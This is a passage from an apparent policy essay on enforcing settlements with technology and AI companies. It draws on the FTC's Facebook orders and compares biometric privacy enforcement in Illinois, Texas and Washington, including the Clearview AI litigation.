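If a company breaks a private settlement, the other party usually has to sue for breach of contract. In federal court, even the original judge normally can't enforce the deal unless the dismissal order keeps that power, as the Supreme Court held in *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994). A consent judgment avoids this problem because it is a court order. A regulator's order can also carry penalties.

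The FTC's settlement with Facebook shows that an order can add long-term duties. The commission approved the settlement in 2012 over claims that Facebook had misled users about their privacy. Facebook paid no penalty, but it had to get users' express consent before sharing certain information and undergo an outside assessment every two years for 20 years, according to The Verge's *FTC approves Facebook privacy settlement*.

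In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had broken the 2012 order, partly by failing to maintain reasonable privacy and security measures. The payment was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue. A court approved the settlement in April 2020, according to the FTC. Without the 2012 order, the FTC would have had little basis for demanding such a penalty.

The 2012 order therefore made a breach expensive but did not prevent it. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of further failures. According to Courthouse News, the agency said that some outside apps had kept access to users' private data until mid-2020 and children using Messenger Kids could sometimes chat with people their parents had not approved.

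### Money or a change in conduct

A company that only has to pay can continue a practice that earns more than the payment. A settlement that restricts the company's conduct can prevent this, but only if someone can tell whether the company has complied. That is hard with an order to take "reasonable" privacy measures, because people can disagree about what is reasonable. The states' settlement with Meta sets a six-hour deadline for answering teenagers' reports, which is easier to check.

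Even a precise promise may not solve the problem that led to the lawsuit. Meta could answer every report on time and still leave dangerous accounts online. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified for the states, told Bansal and Hendrix that companies should have to show substantially better results, and that someone independent should measure the harm young people experience.

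AI settlements also need to define the product broadly. If a developer promises to add a safeguard to one named model, the promise becomes worthless when the company replaces that model, which may happen within months. Applying the promise to any chatbot the company offers to minors would avoid this problem.

### Who checks

Outside assessors can miss serious problems. PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accounting firm Facebook hired for its assessments under the 2012 order, reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of its users through a personality quiz app.

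The 2019 settlement required assessors to do their own testing and no longer let them rely mainly on what Facebook's managers told them. In 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps in the company's privacy program. The stricter rules may have helped it find them, though a different firm might have found them under the old rules.

There is little good evidence on whether outside monitors prevent violations. Authorities tend to assign monitors to companies with bad records, so simply comparing monitored companies with unmonitored ones would make monitoring look ineffective even if it worked.

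Repeat violations are common. In 2021 the US deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said that 10 to 20 percent of major corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. A *New York Times* analysis in 2011 found at least 51 cases in 15 years in which regulators concluded that Wall Street firms had broken antifraud laws they had already promised to obey. Neither figure measures how often these companies would have broken the law without an earlier settlement.

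A settlement should specify who chooses the monitor, who pays, what the monitor can inspect and who reads the reports. Meta's new auditor has access to raw data, which is an improvement on an assessor who relies on management. But its reports apparently must stay confidential, and if they do, outsiders can't check whether the states respond to a bad one.

### Who can return to court

Usually only the people who signed a settlement can enforce it. Courts generally don't let outsiders enforce a government's consent judgment unless its terms allow that, even when the judgment was meant to protect them. The parties to a private settlement could give an attorney general the right to enforce it, but a company would probably pay less to settle on those terms.

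The range of claims a settlement releases also matters. The states' settlement with Meta was mainly about harm to teenagers, but it also settled claims that the company had unlawfully shared Facebook users' information with outsiders, including Cambridge Analytica, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids*. New Mexico did not join the settlement, and a judge there later ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over false statements about its privacy practices, including some made after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

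That is nearly one and a half times the maximum that Meta owes the other 47 states together. An appeal could reduce or overturn the award, and a state that settled gets its money and the changes for teenagers sooner. Still, an attorney general negotiating with an AI developer should be wary of releasing claims that the office has not fully investigated.

### How long the terms last and who can change them

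A long order gives an enforcer time to discover a breach, but it can become outdated. The FTC can reopen one of its own orders if the facts or the law have changed or the public interest requires it. In May 2023 it proposed changing the 2020 Facebook order to stop Meta from making money from minors' data. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya voted to begin the process but questioned whether this restriction was related closely enough to the earlier violations, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*.

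Meta argued that the FTC had no power to rewrite a settlement in this way. The FTC rejected that argument in January 2025 in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*. *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening* (Yuan and Swift, 2026) reports that the government was still resisting Meta's efforts to stop the process in April 2026, after a setback in an appeals court. Meta's lawyer has since told a federal judge that only his court has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The two sides were still arguing about who could change the order more than three years after the FTC's proposal.

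Meta reasonably argues that a company needs to know what it is agreeing to. If a regulator can add new restrictions later, the company has less reason to settle. The parties could avoid much of this dispute by agreeing in advance on when to review the terms, what evidence would justify a change and who decides.

Enforcers can also try to weaken an order. The FTC set aside its own order against the AI company Rytr in 2025 without asking a judge. But a federal judge refused to approve an FTC settlement with TikTok that would have canceled an earlier consent judgment, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026). A consent judgment therefore gives some protection against a change of political leadership, because the company and the enforcer need a judge's approval to drop it.

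Terms can also change automatically. If Meta accepts stricter terms from one state, all the settling states get them within 30 days. The planned one-hour daily limit for teenagers is more fragile. Even if Meta's main rivals accept similar rules, a similar new app could disrupt the arrangement if at least five million teenagers use it for 30 minutes a day over four months.

### Buyers and bankruptcy

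A promise offers little protection if the company can escape it by selling the business. An order may bind a buyer that knows about it. In *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a company's new owner to rehire a worker whom the old owner had unlawfully fired. A buyer can more easily avoid a private contract that it never signed, especially in a bankruptcy sale "free and clear" of claims, the kind Character.AI sought.

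Bankruptcy also treats a duty to pay differently from a duty to obey the law. William Kovacs, who ran a hazardous waste business in Ohio, signed a settlement requiring him to clean up its site, and a court entered it as a judgment. When he didn't clean up the site, a receiver took it over, and the state sought money from Kovacs for the cleanup. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the Supreme Court held that his duty had become a debt, which his bankruptcy wiped out. But the Court stressed that anyone in possession of the site still had to comply with environmental law.

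An enforcer should ask for continuing restrictions on how the company operates, in addition to future payments. The settlement can also require the company to give notice before a sale and make any buyer accept the restrictions in writing. The attorneys general in the Character.AI bankruptcy had no such terms to rely on.

### Four agreements compared

The table applies these questions to the families' settlements with Character.AI, the authors' class settlement with Anthropic in *Bartz*, the states' settlement with Meta and California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI.

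| Question | Character.AI | *Bartz* | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the terms public? | No | Yes | Yes, but audit reports are apparently confidential | Yes |
| Contract or order? | Private contracts | Class settlement approved by a judge | Consent judgment | Contract |
| What must the company do besides pay? | Undisclosed | Destroy pirated files | Limit teenagers' use and check ages | Keep nonprofit control and safety oversight |
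| Who checks? | Nobody, as far as is known | The judge, on how the money is distributed | Independent auditor and a committee of states | Attorney general |
| Who can return to court? | The families and the companies | Class members and Anthropic | The settling states and Meta | Attorney general and OpenAI |
| How long does it last? | Undisclosed | Mostly one-time duties | Payments run for ten years | Both sides can end it by written consent |
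| What happens if the business is sold? | No known protection | Little continuing conduct for a buyer to take over | The court may be able to bind a buyer | 21 days' notice of a change of control |

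## Checking the choice against biometric privacy law

Legislatures rarely give the same duty to different enforcers, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of enforcer matters. Biometric privacy law comes closest to a test. Illinois, Texas and Washington all restrict how businesses use fingerprints, voiceprints and similar identifiers. Illinois lets the people affected sue, while Texas and Washington leave enforcement to their attorneys general.

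### What the three laws require

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) is the strictest biometric privacy law in the United States. Before a business collects someone's fingerprint or scans their face, it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. "Any person aggrieved" by a violation can sue.

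Texas's Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act (CUBI) requires a business to inform people and get their consent, but neither has to be in writing. The act, part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, sets a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.

Washington requires much less. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Biometric Identifiers*, a business can choose between giving notice, obtaining consent and providing a way to prevent later commercial use. "Commercial purpose" mostly means passing the data to someone else for unrelated marketing. The law excludes security uses and any data generated from photographs, so it would not cover a company that builds face templates from pictures posted online.

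| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2008 | April 2009, in its current form | July 2017 |
| Who can sue | Anyone aggrieved | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Money at stake | $1,000 per negligent violation, $5,000 per reckless or intentional one, or actual damages if higher | Up to $25,000 per violation | Penalties under the state's general consumer law |
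| First major case | Facebook, 2015 | Meta, 2022 | No widely reported case |
| Number of cases | 1,356 filed from 2022 to 2025 | Very few; Meta and Google are the best known | No widely reported case |
| Largest recovery | $650 million from Facebook | $1.4 billion from Meta | None widely reported |

### How Illinois's law came into use

A private right of action did not produce enforcement immediately. Plaintiffs filed only about two BIPA lawsuits a year from 2008 through 2016, according to *The Landscape of Privacy Class Actions Continued to Shift* by Maatman and Riley, partners at Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies. The firm counted 57 in 2017, Legal Newsline reports.

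The Illinois Supreme Court removed the main doubt about these claims in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019). An amusement park had scanned a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without telling his mother or getting her consent. Nobody had stolen or misused the print. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, the court held that a person is "aggrieved" when a company violates their rights under the act, even if they suffer no other harm. The judges reasoned that people cannot change a fingerprint after someone steals it, so making them wait for an injury before they can sue would defeat the purpose of the law.

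Two rulings in February 2023 then increased how much companies could owe. *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers* gave plaintiffs five years to sue. In *Cothron v. White Castle*, the court held that a company commits a new violation each time it scans the same person's finger. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had about 9,500 affected employees and estimated it could owe $17 billion, or roughly $1.8 million per employee. According to the National Law Review, the court said judges did not have to award such sums, and it encouraged the legislature to clarify the law. White Castle later settled for about $9.4 million.

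The gap between the two White Castle figures shows that maximum damages are a poor guide to what companies pay. But the larger figure still affects settlement negotiations. A company that believes it has a 1 percent chance of a $17 billion judgment faces an expected loss of $170 million, so it has good reason to settle even a weak claim.

Few companies risked a trial. In the first BIPA case to reach a jury, in 2022, truck drivers won $228 million from the railroad BNSF over fingerprint scans. The judge later threw out the damages, but not the finding that BNSF had broken the law, and the company settled for $75 million.

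### The 2024 limit on damages

On August 2, 2024, Illinois amended the act so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. The change greatly reduced the largest claims. According to Mondaq's *Damages limiting amendment to BIPA applies retroactively*, one plaintiff in *Clay v. Union Pacific* said his employer had scanned his fingerprint 1,500 times, which would have entitled him to $7.5 million at $5,000 a scan. If he is limited to one recovery, he can get at most $5,000 in statutory damages.

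Most trial judges had concluded that the limit did not apply to lawsuits already under way, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Weighs in on Critical BIPA Retroactivity Question* (2026). A federal appeals court disagreed in *Clay* on April 1, 2026. State courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of an Illinois statute, but Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect the ruling to lower settlement values.

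Duane Morris counted 362 BIPA lawsuits in 2022, 417 in 2023, 427 in 2024 and 150 in 2025, a 65 percent drop in the final year. Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) also found a large drop in lawsuits, based on court records, but the lawyers it consulted said the 2024 amendment was only one reason.

Maatman and Riley think filings fell because lawyers moved to statutes that offered more money. For example, lawyers now use California's 1967 wiretapping law, which provides $5,000 per violation, against ordinary website tracking tools. Greater compliance could also explain the fall, since businesses had five years after *Rosenbach* to adopt consent forms, but compliance would normally spread gradually, and filings had been rising until the amendment. If Maatman and Riley are right, the number of lawsuits under a statute depends at least as much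 on the money available per violation as on the number of violations.

BIPA still produces large cases. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, August 2026) reports that an appeals court refused to hear Apple's challenge to class certification. Even if each person received only one $5,000 award, a class of 6.5 million people could claim $32.5 billion. HireVue, which runs video job interviews, agreed to a $3.75 million settlement that would pay claimants about $150 each (Open Class Actions, *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement*, 2026).

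### Facebook in Illinois and Texas

Facebook's photo-tagging tool is the best direct comparison, because Illinois users and the Texas attorney general both sued the company over it. The tool scanned faces in uploaded photos and suggested whom to tag. The Illinois users sued under BIPA in 2015. In January 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $550 million, but the judge doubted that this was enough, and the company raised its offer to $650 million.

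Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued Meta in February 2022, in the state's first lawsuit under CUBI, its biometric privacy law. The current version of the law had been in effect for nearly 13 years. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years. No official had to explain why the state waited so long, and individual Texans could not sue in the meantime. A 2023 Texas bill would have let affected individuals recover the penalty, but the current law does not allow this.

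The Texas settlement was more than twice as large as the Illinois one, but Texas has many more people. Facebook paid about $51 per resident in Illinois and $46 in Texas. The similarity may be a coincidence, or Texas may have used the Illinois settlement as a starting point. Still, these figures give no reason to think either enforcer was much better at getting money from the company.

In Illinois, more than a fifth of the class filed claims and were due at least $345 each, and the lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15 percent of the fund. The Texas settlement went to the state, which had also hired private law firms to help with the case.

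The timing favors private enforcement. In November 2021, Facebook announced it would shut down the tagging system and delete more than a billion face templates. The Illinois users had sued six years earlier, and Texas sued three months later. The Illinois case was probably one reason for the shutdown, but the company was also under a 2019 FTC order covering face recognition and cited wider public concern.

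Texas's lawsuit could still deter other companies, and it gave the state a record of enforcement. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims about biometric data, location tracking and private browsing. But the legislature has since narrowed CUBI. From January 2026, it does not cover using biometric identifiers to develop or train AI, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. A developer could therefore train an image generator on Texans' faces without violating CUBI, no matter how actively the attorney general enforces it.

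### Features that companies withheld

Some companies have responded to the laws by withholding features in particular states. In 2018 Google released a tool that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings, but did not offer it in Illinois or Texas. In 2022 Meta temporarily switched off some face filters in the same two states, although it said the filters did not use facial recognition. When Amazon introduced face recognition for its Ring doorbells in 2025, it left out Illinois, Texas and the city of Portland, Oregon.

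Google made its decision before Texas had sued anyone under CUBI. A large company with good lawyers may take a $25,000 penalty seriously even if the state has never used it. None of the three companies left out Washington, whose law covers much less and can be enforced only by the attorney general. In these cases, the content of the law seems to have mattered more than who enforced it.

These examples are weak evidence about smaller companies. A local employer in Texas that buys a fingerprint time clock may never have heard of CUBI, while one in Illinois might learn about BIPA from a competitor that was sued by a former employee. It is also unclear whether withholding a feature is a good result. Doing so protects bystanders whom a doorbell would otherwise scan without consent, but it prevents people from choosing to use a harmless art app.

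### Clearview AI

Clearview AI has faced almost every kind of enforcer. The company collects photographs from public websites and uses AI to turn them into a searchable database of faces. After *The New York Times* revealed the extent of its business in January 2020, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), several other organizations and many individuals sued. European regulators also opened investigations.

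The ACLU sued Clearview in an Illinois state court in May 2020, seeking restrictions rather than damages, and settled two years later. A court order permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with BIPA. In practice, this ended most of the company's private business across the country. Clearview also had to stop serving Illinois police for five years, until May 2027, and let Illinois residents opt out.

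This is probably the most important change in conduct that BIPA has produced, but it had a large gap. BIPA does not apply to government agencies or contractors working for them. Clearview kept selling to police and federal agencies elsewhere, and it now sells only to government agencies and their contractors.

The class actions were harder to settle because Clearview had little money. Its investment and government contracts had dried up during the litigation, according to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. A retired judge who mediated the talks said the company could not pay even tens of millions of dollars. The lawyers therefore negotiated the equivalent of a 23 percent stake in Clearview, which the class could cash in if the company was sold or went public. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17 percent of Clearview's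 revenue since the settlement's approval.

Clearview's estimated value in January 2024 was $225 million, which made the stake worth about $52 million. The class potentially included anyone in the United States whose face had appeared online. If 50 million people claimed equal shares, each would get about a dollar before lawyers' fees.

None of the eight original class representatives accepted the Clearview settlement. Some of their lawyers wanted instead to settle for restrictions on the company's conduct, keep litigating until it went bankrupt, or pursue its customers. The lead lawyers replaced the eight representatives with four people who accepted. Class representatives offer weak protection against a bad settlement if the lawyers can replace them with people who will sign.

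Two class members objected with the help of Public Citizen, which argued that the settlement effectively made people endorse the activity they had sued over. The victims' stake would be worth more as Clearview collected more faces and sold more searches. A bipartisan group of states also opposed the deal. They wanted it to restrict Clearview's use of the class members' data or at least let everyone in the country opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

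The appeals court threw out the settlement on July 13, 2026, but for the narrower reason that nobody had negotiated for the people who would get the least. Judge Hamilton (2026) explained in *In re Clearview AI* that Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. All the representatives who approved this split belonged to one of the favored groups. The ratios might still have been fair, because BIPA claims are stronger than the others.

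The court did not object to the equity stake or the lack of new restrictions. Clearview was unlikely to give up its business voluntarily, and a trial might have bankrupted it before it paid anyone. The parties can try again with a separate representative for the nationwide class. More than six years after the first lawsuits, the class members have received nothing.

European regulators imposed larger fines, but as of late 2025 Clearview was not known to have paid any of them. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million when Clearview did not comply, which brought the total to almost €96 million. Clearview has no office in the EU and denied that the regulators had authority over it. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, partly because executives who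 risk arrest when they travel may be harder to shield from enforcement than a company with no European assets.

The United Kingdom's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year, ruling that the regulator had no authority over a company serving foreign law enforcement. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, but Clearview could still contest the fine itself.

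The ACLU got the clearest result because it asked for something Clearview could do without money and an American court could enforce. The class lawyers needed a solvent defendant, and the European regulators needed assets or executives within their reach. Most frontier developers are much richer than Clearview, but a regulator could have the same trouble with a small foreign company that releases a dangerous model.

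### Limits of a three-state comparison

Illinois also has a stricter law than Texas and Washington, so a business can break it by omitting a document that the other two states do not require. The number of lawsuits is therefore not enough to conclude that Illinois's approach works best. A thousand lawsuits could mean that private plaintiffs found a thousand serious breaches, or that the law made it profitable to sue over minor ones.

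The states differ in other ways too. Illinois has many lawyers who specialize in class actions, and Texas has an attorney general who is eager to sue technology companies. A different attorney general might have used CUBI in 2012 or not at all. Comparing one state that relies on private suits with two that rely on attorneys general cannot separate these differences from the effect of who enforces the law.

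Compliance is also difficult to observe from court records, because they omit both companies that delete fingerprints on time and companies that break the law without getting caught. A better test would compare similar employers on either side of the Illinois border, before and after *Rosenbach*, and check how many had consent forms and deletion schedules. It would also need to count the businesses that stopped using biometric technology, since some might have used it safely.

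### The dispute over private suits

Supporters of private enforcement can point out that BIPA made companies pay for conduct that Texas ignored for years. By 2024, BIPA settlements had totaled more than $1 billion over a decade, according to Duane Morris (2024). Private plaintiffs also sued ordinary employers, which an attorney general with a small staff would rarely have time to investigate. Because plaintiffs could win awards without proving injury, businesses had a reason to obtain consent before anything went wrong.

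Opponents say much of this money rewarded lawyers for finding missing paperwork. An employee who puts a finger on a time clock every morning knows the machine is scanning it. Goldberg and Hansen, in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, call BIPA the "poster child" for lawsuits without injuries and argue that only governments should enforce AI regulations. Both work for Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies.

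A study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, found that plaintiffs received an average of $506 while their lawyers received $11.5 million. This comparison is misleading because it sets one person's payment against a fee for representing thousands. If 50,000 people each received $506, their payments would total $25.3 million, and an $11.5 million fee would be 31 percent of the combined amount, which is a substantial but not unusual share for a class action.

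The payments can also be far higher than the $69 typical in the FTC's study of consumer settlements. Workers at the manufacturer Thermoflex could claim about $900 each from a $9 million settlement, according to *$9 million settlement ends Thermoflex BIPA class action lawsuit* (Aljets, 2026).

The complaint about paperwork is more persuasive, though the paperwork has a purpose. The required notice is supposed to tell employees whether their employer sends their fingerprints to another company or keeps them for years after they leave, which they cannot learn from seeing the scanner. The real problem under *Cothron* was that an employer could owe more for forgetting a form than for causing a serious injury, and the legislature fixed most of that without abolishing private suits.

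Goldberg and Hansen also argue that public officials use better judgment because they investigate before they sue and can let a company correct an honest mistake. In 2021 California's attorney general said that 75 percent of companies that received a notice under the state's consumer privacy law came into compliance. A warning may well be the best response to a confusing new rule. But Texas's long inactivity shows that an attorney general can also use that judgment to do nothing. A company that expects a warning also has less reason to comply before it receives one.

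BIPA's reputation now influences debates about other technology laws. In 2024 Vermont's legislature passed a privacy bill with a limited private right of action. It covered only data brokers and companies handling data on at least 100,000 residents, and it would have lasted from 2027 to 2029. Governor Phil Scott vetoed the bill anyway, saying the right would make Vermont "more hostile than any other state to many businesses".

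California took the opposite approach in SB 243, which lets injured users of companion chatbots sue. Requiring an injury avoids the result in *Rosenbach*, but the $1,000 minimum award applies "per violation". The law does not specify whether an operator that lacks a required safeguard commits one violation per user or one per conversation, so the minimum for someone who has had 500 conversations could be $1,000 or $500,000. Illinois courts and legislators spent years on the same question about fingerprint scans.
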